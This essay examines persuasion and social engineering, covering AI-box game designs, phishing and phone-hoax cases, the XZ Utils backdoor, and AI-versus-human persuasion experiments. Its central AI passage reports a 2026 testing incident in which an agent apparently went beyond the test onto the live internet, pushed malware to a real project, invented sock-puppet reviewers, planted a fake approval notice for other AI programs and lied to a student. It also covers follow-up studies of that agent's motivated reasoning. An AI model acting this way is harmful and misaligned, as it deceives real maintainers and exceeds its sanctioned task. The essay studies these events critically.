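A proper test would use gatekeepers who hadn't asked to play. Researchers could recruit 200 members of the public, promise each of them $200 for keeping the box shut, and randomly assign them to two equal groups. The first group would face a skilled persuader. The second would get a single polite request for release, followed by two hours of neutral conversation. The second group's results would show how many people open the box because they are bored or curious or want to be helpful, and only releases in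 the first group beyond that number would count as persuasion.

Gatekeepers would lose the payment if they yielded, but a flat payment rewards stubbornness as well as good judgment. Researchers could instead tell gatekeepers that some of the imaginary AIs are safe and others aren't, and pay them for each correct decision. That would be closer to a real gatekeeper's job, but a less direct test of the claim that nobody can persuade a person who has firmly decided to refuse.

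Every game also needs the same background story. Alexandra Surdina, a colleague of pinkgothic's, reviewed the game against Tarwedge and accepted it as a win. But the players had agreed beforehand that competent engineers had built the AI, and she thought this might have made the gatekeeper more trusting. She and pinkgothic concluded that the rules should supply a neutral setting instead of leaving it to the players.

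The researchers would announce each game before it began and publish every result, so that the record included the games in which the gatekeeper refused to release the AI. They might not have to publish the conversations. One of datawitch's readers suggested that a trusted third party could read each log and answer fixed questions, such as whether the AI player offered a real bribe and whether the gatekeeper released the AI to publicize AI safety.

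A hundred games against skilled persuaders would be enough for a useful answer. If all 100 gatekeepers refused, the true release rate for similar people and persuaders would probably be below about 3 per cent. If ten gave in, it would probably be between 5 and 18 per cent. At $20 an hour for each player, 100 two-hour games would cost $8,000, plus at most $20,000 for paying the gatekeepers who held out. The comparison group would roughly double the total. Arenamontanus also wanted to know whether an AI player could get past a group of gatekeepers. Testing groups would cost more but would be closer to how a careful organisation might guard a dangerous system.

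Nobody in these discussions could point to such a study, and money probably isn't the main reason. Arenamontanus thought the people best placed to run one had already convinced themselves and preferred to work on other problems. People who play the AI well are also reluctant. After the two losses, Tuxedage raised the price to $3,000 a game, with another $3,000 for a win, and hoped nobody would accept. A language model could now play the AI instead, as many times as the researchers liked and with the same instructions each time.

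The games can be unpleasant for both sides. pinkgothic was physically shaking at the end, and Tuxedage was disgusted by some of the methods the rules allowed. A university ethics committee would probably forbid those methods, so a well-run experiment might underestimate what a ruthless persuader could do.

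## Social engineering by phone, email and chat

Criminals and pranksters talked strangers into breaking rules long before anyone played the AI-box game, and they don't have to follow research ethics rules. Their targets also have something real to lose, but unlike the game's gatekeeper, they seldom know what they are agreeing to.

### Why people count as part of the system

Security engineers consider everyone who can change what a system does to be part of it. A help-desk worker who can reset passwords is as much a part of the system as the software that stores them. If an attacker can persuade that worker to reset the wrong password, stronger encryption makes no difference. Engineers therefore ask how often such workers are fooled and what an intruder can reach when they are.

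Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* estimated that about 60 per cent of breaches involved a human element. That category includes people who sent a file to the wrong address as well as people who believed a lie, so persuasion accounts for a smaller share.

A security system can treat people as components without blaming them. In *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Angela Sasse found that staff broke password rules largely because the rules got in the way of their work and nobody had explained the threats. A good design tolerates some mistakes. In early 2017 Google began requiring its staff to log in with a physical security key, so a stolen password was no longer enough to get in. The company told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since then. (Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender,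 usually to obtain a password or get someone to open a harmful file.) The employees were presumably as easy to fool as before, but an attacker gained much less by fooling one.

### Telephone calls

Kevin Mitnick, the best-known social engineer, did much of his work by telephone. In his memoir *Ghost in the Wires* (2011), he describes calling Motorola in the early 1990s to ask for the confidential source code of a new mobile phone. He claimed to work at another Motorola site. Over several calls he learned who ran the project and who was covering for her while she was on holiday. He then told the stand-in that her manager had promised him the code, and she sent it.

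When a technical restriction blocked the transfer, the stand-in asked a security manager, who helped her send the files. He treated her question as a technical problem and apparently never asked who the caller was. Consulting a colleague protects an organisation only if the colleague examines the request itself, and the manager started from the stand-in's belief that it was genuine.

The FBI arrested Mitnick in February 1995, and he spent about five years in custody. In March 2000, shortly after his release, he told a US Senate committee that deceiving people had worked so well that "I rarely had to resort to a technical attack". The details of the Motorola call come from Mitnick, who had a reputation to maintain. Even if his account is entirely true, the employee thought she was doing a routine favour for a colleague, so she never decided to give a stranger her employer's secrets.

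On 9 April 2004, a man telephoned a McDonald's restaurant in Mount Washington, Kentucky, claimed to be a police officer, and said that a young employee had stolen a customer's purse. He asked an assistant manager to detain and search her. Over about three hours, his instructions became increasingly degrading. The assistant manager brought in her fiancé to guard the employee, whom he sexually assaulted on the caller's orders. Using only his voice, the caller made the story believable by speaking with police authority and claiming to have the assistant manager's superiors on another line. He also began with a request that seemed merely unpleasant and made each later one only somewhat worse than the last.

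The hoax ended when the manager asked a maintenance worker to take over, and he refused. He had heard none of the earlier steps, so he judged the request on its own. The manager then called her boss, who had not been talking to the police. The fiancé went to prison. A jury acquitted the man accused of making the call, and in 2007 another jury ordered McDonald's to pay the employee $6.1 million. The company had known about earlier, similar hoaxes. Louisville's *Courier-Journal* found about 70 such calls to restaurants and shops in about 30 states over roughly a decade.

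This is some of the strongest evidence that words alone can lead ordinary people to do terrible things. The manager had no grudge against the employee and nothing to gain. But she believed she was obeying the law, and an AI in a box can't easily claim to be a policeman. The record also doesn't show how many managers hung up.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s measured how many people obeyed orders given in person and by telephone. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. With the experimenter in the room, about two-thirds of the volunteers continued to the highest level. When he left and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth did, and some of the others pretended to obey while giving weaker shocks. Even a one-in-five success rate is enough for a hoaxer who can keep calling restaurants until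 someone obeys.

### Typed messages

Text removes the voice as well, yet by the mid-1990s thieves were using it to steal passwords on America Online (AOL), then a leading American online service. They sent customers instant messages, posing as AOL staff and asking them to confirm their passwords or billing details. The request seemed plausible because it arrived inside AOL's own software, and many customers were new to being online and didn't know how the company's staff behaved.

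In *Early Phishing* (2011), Koceilah Rekouche recalled how AOHell, a program he wrote as a teenager, automated these messages so that a thief didn't have to type anything until somebody answered. AOL responded with a standing notice in its message windows that its staff would never ask for a password. This notice asked customers to follow the fixed policy of refusal, and they lost nothing by doing so because no honest employee would make the request. Phishing continued by moving to email and to other companies' customers.

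In December 2007 the security company PC Tools warned of CyberLover, a Russian program that flirted with people in chat rooms and tried to get their names, contact details and photographs. According to PC Tools, it could start relationships with up to ten people in half an hour and compile a report on each. It offered several personalities, and the company thought many people would struggle to tell it from a human.

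The program was primitive by today's standards, but flirting is easy to imitate. People in such chat rooms expect compliments and personal questions, and they tend to guess favourably about what they don't know of the other person, much as Walther's hyperpersonal model predicts. PC Tools sold protection against malicious software, so it had an interest in alarming people. It described what CyberLover could do but did not say how many people the program had approached or how many had told it anything useful. The case shows that criminals saw the value of an automated flirt by 2007, but not how well it worked.

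In romance fraud, a human criminal meets someone on a dating site or social network and writes to them every day, often for months, before asking for money. The stated reason may be a medical emergency, a trip to meet in person, or a joint investment. In 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 17,910 complaints about romance and confidence fraud, with losses of about $672 million, or some $37,500 per complaint. Police in the United Kingdom recorded about 9,400 reports and £106 million in losses in the year to March 2025, an average of roughly £11,000 per report.

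These totals leave out people who were too ashamed to report the crime or never realised it was one. The averages are also higher than a typical loss, because a few victims lose everything they own. Many of these relationships also involve more than text, since the fraudster may send stolen photographs or talk by phone.

Romance fraud often ends only when the victim runs out of money or when a bank or relative intervenes. Some victims reject police warnings that it is a fraud and keep paying. These cases fit the argument that an AI could exploit months of trust more easily than it could win over a suspicious stranger in one evening. They are weaker evidence about suspicious strangers, because fraudsters abandon people who stop replying and only the few who continue reach the stage of paying. Chatbots can now write the daily messages, and researchers have tested them in simulated investment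 scams.

### The campaign against one maintainer

The XZ Utils case is closer to the gatekeeper's situation, because the attackers needed one particular person's consent and worked almost entirely in text. XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, had maintained it for years without pay. As maintainer, he decided which changes entered the project.

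The programmer Russ Cox used public emails to trace the campaign back to 2021 in his *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Someone using the name Jia Tan opened an account that year and began sending small, useful improvements. In the spring of 2022, other unknown people complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and that the project needed a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that this was "an unpaid hobby project". He also mentioned that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

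Jia Tan gained permission to change the code directly and did legitimate work for another year. In February and March 2024, two releases published under that name contained a hidden backdoor, which would have let its owner take control of many computers running Linux. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of an unrelated program when he noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but hardly any of the versions that most organisations use.

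Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan or proved that whoever was behind that name also wrote the complaints, although the accounts that complained had almost no other history and stopped posting afterwards. If the same people were behind all the accounts, they used one invented person to offer patient help and others to make it uncomfortable for Collin to keep refusing it. Each request was reasonable on its own, and Collin did need another maintainer.

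The attackers succeeded with one person, but they had many to choose from. Their success seems not to have the same explanation as phishing, which works because somebody among thousands will always make a mistake. However, thousands of important projects depend on one or two tired volunteers, and an attacker can look for a maintainer who is already asking for help. Other campaigns may have failed without anyone noticing. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used web software, reported that it had received a suspicious series of emails urging it to appoint a little-known newcomer as a maintainer of one of its projects, which it had refused to do.

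### Counting the failures

Cases such as Mitnick's and Jia Tan's are famous because they succeeded, which makes persuasion look more reliable than it is. Suppose that 1,000 equally skilled con artists each make ten calls, and that each call has an even chance of success. The chance that one of them succeeds every time is:

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024

On average, about one of the thousand will therefore have a perfect record by luck alone. If only that person writes a memoir, readers will take them for a master who never fails. Even if every detail in the memoir is accurate, readers could overestimate the chance that the person's next call will succeed.

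*Spamalytics* (2008) probably reports the lowest success rate in this literature. Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to send advertisements. Nearly 350 million emails for an online pharmacy produced 28 attempted purchases, about one for every 12 million emails. Filters stopped most messages before anybody could read them, so the figure greatly understates how persuasive the text was. The study still shows that sending text can be so cheap that even a negligible success rate may be profitable.

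Telephone callers did far better in a contest at the 2010 DEF CON hacker convention, where competitors rang large companies and tried to collect harmless facts, such as which web browser the staff used. The rules banned requests for passwords and other sensitive information. The organisers reported that only 5 of the 135 employees refused to reveal anything. Almost everyone will answer a polite question that seems unimportant. Callers such as Mitnick used such questions to learn enough to sound like colleagues.

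Two large field studies of phishing give the most useful rates, because the researchers knew exactly how many people had received each message.

| | Swiss-based company | UC San Diego Health |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Lain and colleagues (2022) | Ho and colleagues (2025) |
| Employees | 14,733 | More than 19,500 |
| Length | 15 months | 8 months |
| Simulated attacks | 8 emails to each employee | 10 campaigns |
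| Fell for at least one | 32 per cent clicked a link or attachment | More than half clicked a link |

Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun ran the first of these, *Phishing in Organizations*. About a quarter of the employees went further than clicking and did something dangerous, such as entering a password. If everyone had had the same chance of clicking on each email, a total of 32 per cent over eight emails would mean a rate of about 4.7 per cent per email:

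1 − (1 − 0.047)⁸ ≈ 0.32

Phishing emails vary widely in how well they work. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues found that fewer than 2 per cent of recipients at a hospital system fell for a message about updating an email password, whereas about 31 per cent fell for one about changes to the holiday policy. The best message was thus some 17 times as effective as the worst. An attacker who can predict which message will work therefore gains a great deal, as the argument about searching for the right message assumes. Yet even the best message failed with more than two-thirds of its recipients.

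Training helped little. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and how often they fell for the emails. Employees who received instruction immediately after clicking had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained staff, and most people spent a minute or less on the training page. Those who completed an interactive lesson did better afterwards, but they may have been more careful to begin with. In the Swiss study, voluntary training after a click seemed to make employees slightly more likely to fall for later emails, perhaps because they felt the company was protecting them.

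These results don't contradict the experiments by Sagarin and colleagues, in which a short text made people more resistant to deceptive advertisements. Those participants had the task of judging advertisements, whereas an employee reading one email is also trying to get through dozens of others. Lain and colleagues had more success with a button for reporting suspicious emails. Enough employees used it quickly enough for the company to detect a new campaign within minutes, so reports from careful employees could protect the others.

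A message that fools 2 per cent of its readers will almost certainly fool somebody if 1,000 employees of a company read it, but it has only a 2 per cent chance of fooling a specific employee.

Attackers with many targets can even benefit from being unconvincing. In a 2012 paper, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research asked why fraudsters who promise a share of a hidden fortune still claim to come from Nigeria, when so many people recognise the story. He argued that sending an email costs almost nothing, but dealing with each reply takes hours of work. An absurd story puts off sceptics who would waste the fraudster's time, so mainly the most credulous people reply. A persuader with only one gatekeeper can't filter targets this way and has to convince that person, even if they are a sceptic.

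A prepared gatekeeper also differs from these employees in knowing about the attempt beforehand. No phishing study warns people that the next message is an attack and then asks them to comply anyway. If one did, the success rate would presumably fall close to zero, because the deception would be gone. Yudkowsky's claim is about what a persuader could still achieve against someone who has been warned.

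### An AI agent and a sceptical student

In July 2026 an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email and websites) tried to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well such agents could break into computers, using simulated networks in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to the company's own model, Mythos 5.

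| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to a few connected episodes, and the most serious came from a single Mythos 5 agent. After failing to solve the task in the intended way, the agent came across a free network-scanning program called myNetwork on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. It wrongly concluded that the program's developer was connected with the test, and that getting malicious code into myNetwork would let it reach its target. As in the XZ Utils case, it needed the maintainer to accept the code.

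The agent looked up the project's maintainers and then, under the username miraholt31, proposed a change that supposedly fixed a crash. It also emailed two developers under invented identities and left a fake automated notice, meant for other AI programs, that the change already had approval.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the proposed change by chance. He told Reuters, in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), that more than 20 employers had turned him down for summer internships, so he was looking for projects he could help with to improve his CV. He saw that the change contained hidden malware and posted a public warning.

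According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent denied the accusation, altered the code to look harmless, said that the suspicious part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. A second user created by the agent then joined the discussion. This user, "Lena Brandt", was supposedly an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork, and reported having reviewed the code independently and found nothing wrong.

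A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post the second opinion a few minutes after its own rebuttal, so that it would read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Its first account then thanked the second for the verification.

Demir began to doubt himself. The replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", he told Reuters. That was a reasonable response to what he could see. Suppose that he had been 75 per cent sure the code was malicious, which is odds of 3 to 1. The author's denial should hardly change this, because a guilty author would deny it too. But suppose that an honest reviewer is four times as likely to find nothing wrong with clean code as with malicious code. After such a review:

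new odds = 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, or a probability of about 43 per cent

With these invented numbers, one apparently independent reviewer makes an innocent explanation more likely than a guilty one. If the reviewer and the author are the same agent, the review is no stronger evidence than the denial, and Demir should have stayed at about 75 per cent. The agent could change his mind without a brilliant argument, as long as he counted it as two independent sources.

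Demir stopped weighing the witnesses' accounts and checked the code. He ran it in an isolated environment and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help him assess it. Both checks supported his original conclusion, so he stood by it. The maintainer confirmed that the change contained malware and closed it "for security reasons". The episode lasted 34.5 hours, according to the technical report's timeline.

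Demir assumed he had caught a human hacker, and learned it was an AI only when AISI contacted him. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he said, adding that he hadn't thought an AI could lie to real developers.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, and GitHub suspended the false accounts. But AISI concluded that in several cases the outcome had been close and had depended on human vigilance. According to Willison's diagram, a suspicious outsider tested some of the agent's code in an isolated environment and, in doing so, briefly gave the agent access to that environment.

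The agent's attempt at persuasion failed, but it made Demir, who was alert and technically trained, doubt a correct conclusion he had already announced in public. He could settle the question by running the code, without trusting anybody. Most of a persuader's claims, such as a promise to behave well after release, can't be tested so quickly. The maintainer also had the advantage of hearing from someone on the other side, which the AI-box rules don't provide. It is unknown what the maintainer would have done without Demir's warning.

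The agent also moved much faster than Jia Tan, who spent more than two years building a record of useful work before exploiting it. As miraholt31, a stranger to the project, the agent proposed a change and demanded approval almost at once. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Reuters that the agent had "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception". The agent did not match the best human deceivers, and because AISI gave no human the same task, the incident can't show whether an average person would have done better or worse.

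### The test conditions, and what the agent knew

AISI urged caution in interpreting the incident. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure what the models could do at their most capable. The public couldn't buy the models in that configuration. AISI had observed a few events under very specific conditions and could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

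The agent's instructions also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in them led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the full explanation, because agents also took unauthorized actions in runs where they had what they needed. The instructions neither requested nor prohibited deceiving people. AISI had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told not to target real people. The security writer Schneier read the full instructions and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any, which would mean they had followed the instructions too literally.

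It is harder to establish whether the agent knew that the people were real, and AISI said in August that the evidence was mixed. In its reasoning, the agent called them "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise, but at other points it seemed to recognise that it was acting in the real world. If it believed they were characters, the incident is weaker evidence that it is willing to deceive real people.

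AISI's researchers returned to the question in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They reconstructed the moment just before the agent submitted its malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. These additions suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The researchers then let Mythos 5 continue, simulating the internet so that nobody could be harmed.

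Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they stopped and asked it directly, it usually needed only about four additions to answer that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the task. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) opens by saying that the model kept attacking after it was told its targets were real. That describes these later simulations, but in July nobody had told the model that its targets were real.

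The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same kind of file. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was simply to finish the task.

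This evidence comes largely from the model's own written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour. The replays were also simulations, and Mythos 5 sometimes considered that they might be. The replays make it unlikely that the July attack was a misunderstanding that a little more information would have corrected, but they can't show what the agent "believed" when it invented Lena Brandt.

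Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60 per cent of its runs, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent. Anthropic's later models did so in 1 per cent or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

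These percentages measure how often a model will try to deceive someone. Another AI played every human in the simulations, so the results don't show how often a real maintainer would have given in. The only evidence on that is still the exchange in July, when one maintainer refused the request and had a student's warning in front of him.

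## Experiments on opinions: AI against skilled human persuaders

Researchers can compare AI with skilled people more easily when the aim is to change an opinion, because both can talk to the same kind of listener about the same topics in the same chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 listeners. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting data, so they had less freedom to pick out flattering results afterwards. They published the results in June 2026 and later revised the paper.

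### The contest

Three of the experiments compared listeners' ratings of ten statements proposing UK policies before and after a typed chat of about 14 minutes. Each statement also named a drawback of its policy, and one called for a later state pension age despite the burden on older workers with demanding jobs. Software paired each listener at random with an AI or with a human persuader who was online at the time, and the two could exchange up to ten turns. Nobody told listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

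The researchers tried to give the human side a good chance:

| Human persuaders | What the researchers gave them | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; a £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; a bonus for each conversation; 4 days' notice; about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
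| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; the same prizes and bonuses; choice of issues; 3 weeks' notice; 8 hours of paid research; about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; the same prizes; a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who competed over three weeks. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The AI's own effect averaged about 12.9 points across the three experiments.

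No individual persuader did better than the AI either. The best, a debater who had received extra coaching, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI in the first two experiments. Most persuaders held no more than a few dozen conversations, so the researchers used a method that pulls extreme scores towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were above the AI's by more than the usual margin of error. If the persuaders and the AI had been equally persuasive, about 16 would have been expected by chance.

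These results answer part of nostalgebraist's doubt that AI could exceed the best human persuaders. In short typed chats about policy, AI is already more persuasive than the best people the researchers could recruit. But its lead over the best of them is about four points on a 100-point scale, far less influence than a super-cult would have.

The AI's lead was larger among listeners who agreed less with the policy at the start. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement, and 3.7 points for someone three quarters of the way up. Listeners who agreed less had more room to move towards agreement, which may explain some of the difference.

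### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second, so it might have won by saying more, without choosing its words better. The second experiment tested this by helping the debaters and handicapping the AI.

Of the 56 debaters, 43 returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener. They could also look up what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more checkable claims. Their effect rose by only about one point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

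The researchers then ran a slowed version of the AI. They made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply, which was easy to arrange. Controlling the length was harder, because models follow word limits only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new limit every day:

next target = (debaters' average − share of chats done × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share of chats done)

Suppose the debaters average 54 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40 per cent of its chats. The next target is then (54 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 50 words, because replies of that average length in the remaining chats would bring the AI's overall average down to 54. In the experiment, the slowed AI averaged about 55 words.

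Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

So speed and volume explain the AI's lead over the experts. They don't explain most of its persuasiveness. The coached debaters moved listeners by 9.7 points, so the slowed AI moved them by about the same amount and the unrestricted AI by about 13.8:

share of words kept = 55 ÷ 294 ≈ 19 per cent

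share of effect kept = 9.7 ÷ 13.8 ≈ 70 per cent

If the effect had been proportional to the number of words, the slowed AI's effect would have been only about 2.6 points. Using fewer words reduced its effect much less than proportionally, and it still matched some of the best debaters in the world after they had spent two days studying its methods.

The researchers changed length and delay together, so the test can't show which mattered more. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply might simply have bored participants, and they enjoyed the slowed AI less, by 6.4 points on a 100-point scale. But their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much, and they also found it more human.

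The chat rules slowed the human persuaders too. Nobody could paste text, which kept out AI-written messages, and the human persuaders couldn't start typing until the listener had replied. In an ordinary messaging app, a campaigner with a file of prepared answers could reply much faster, so the AI's lead might be smaller.

### Checkable claims, true and false

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI about 12. Across the groups of people and AIs, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a clear difference in persuasive effect between people and AIs.

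That correlation rests on a small number of group averages, and groups that made more claims generally wrote more of everything. The slowed AI's results also fit poorly with the theory that claims explain the lead. Coaching raised the debaters from about 3 claims per conversation to 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters in messages of similar length, yet was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the number of claims matters less than the correlation suggests.

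Making more claims was associated with more persuasion, whether the claims were true or false, and listeners failed to tell the true ones from the false ones. Their failure is unsurprising because checking 37 claims at a minute each would take more than twice as long as the conversation.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger set of experiments, examined the relation between accuracy and persuasion more closely. The researchers had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81 per cent as accurate. When they told a recent version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

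The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Models that made more false claims were also no more persuasive, once the researchers had controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims may arise because a model told to produce one fact after another runs out of reliable ones. An AI that persuades by making many claims may therefore still mislead people, even without any plan to deceive them.

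The experiments also allow a rough guess at how much further volume could take an AI. Cutting the claims from 37 to 12 cost the AI 4.2 points. If each doubling adds the same amount:

gain per doubling = 4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 4.2 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points

People already spend about half of a typical chat reading the AI's replies. The AI could therefore roughly double its output before they ran out of time, which would add two or three points. A larger gain would require longer conversations or better-chosen words.

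### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The 2025 experiments also compared several ways of improving a chatbot:

| Change to the AI | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in its initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several draft replies (openly available models) | 2.3 |
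| The same method (leading commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Picking among drafts tests the argument about searching for the right message in practice. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

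Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use this method to build persuasive systems. A small model can run on a laptop, but here a copy of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model, scored its replies, so a laptop alone would not have been enough.

Just telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could worked better than having it use moral reframing or deep canvassing, two techniques that people use to change minds. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and listens without judging. These methods may depend on a human relationship, or the models may have used them badly.

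The researchers estimated that an AI combining the best options for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

### How little personal details helped

The smallest gain in the table came from personalisation, which means using information about the listener. In the simplest of several methods, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the AI the listener's initial rating and a written explanation of it. In others, they also used details such as age, gender and party to train the AI or choose its replies. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added more than one point.

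Other experiments have mostly found little or uncertain benefit from tailoring. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* reports that messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than its generic ones, even when it had more details about the reader. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, told GPT-4 to write in the style of the reader's political party. On average this made no clear difference, possibly because readers correctly identified the intended party only 46 per cent of the time.

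The best-known result in favour of personalisation has become weaker. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. In pairings where the AI and the human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal details about its opponent was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. That comparison alone does not show how much the details helped. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that finding in September 2026 because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is still positive, but its range of uncertainty runs from slightly lower odds of greater agreement to more than double the odds.

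Tailoring can also make a message less persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared written charity appeals in two experiments. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one of them, and messages aimed at the wrong kind of reader did worse than generic ones in both.

This pattern fits the suggestion in *levels of superpersuasion* that people don't differ much in what moves them, which would also explain why knowing someone's age and party helps an AI so little. But an assistant that someone confides in for a year learns much more than a few facts and a short statement of opinion, and none of these experiments tested whether that much knowledge makes an AI more persuasive.

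### From opinions to money

An AI that changes someone's opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations affected both attitudes and actions, such as signing petitions, but that the sizes of the two effects were unrelated. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to act.

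In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Listeners chatted by text with a canvasser or an AI for about ten minutes, then split a £1 bonus between the charity and themselves. The researchers told the AI to explain what an individual donation achieves, a kind of information that had increased political action in the earlier research.

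The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.4 pence and the AI raised it by 17.2 pence, compared with a control group that chatted about something else. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 10.8 pence (95 per cent confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1). More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who did gave larger amounts.

Listeners also rated the AI higher on every technique the researchers asked about, including ones it had no instructions to use. For example, it did more to get them to plan how they would donate and to lead them from a small commitment to a larger one. This suggests that its success did not come only from supplying facts, whereas much of its lead on policy questions did.

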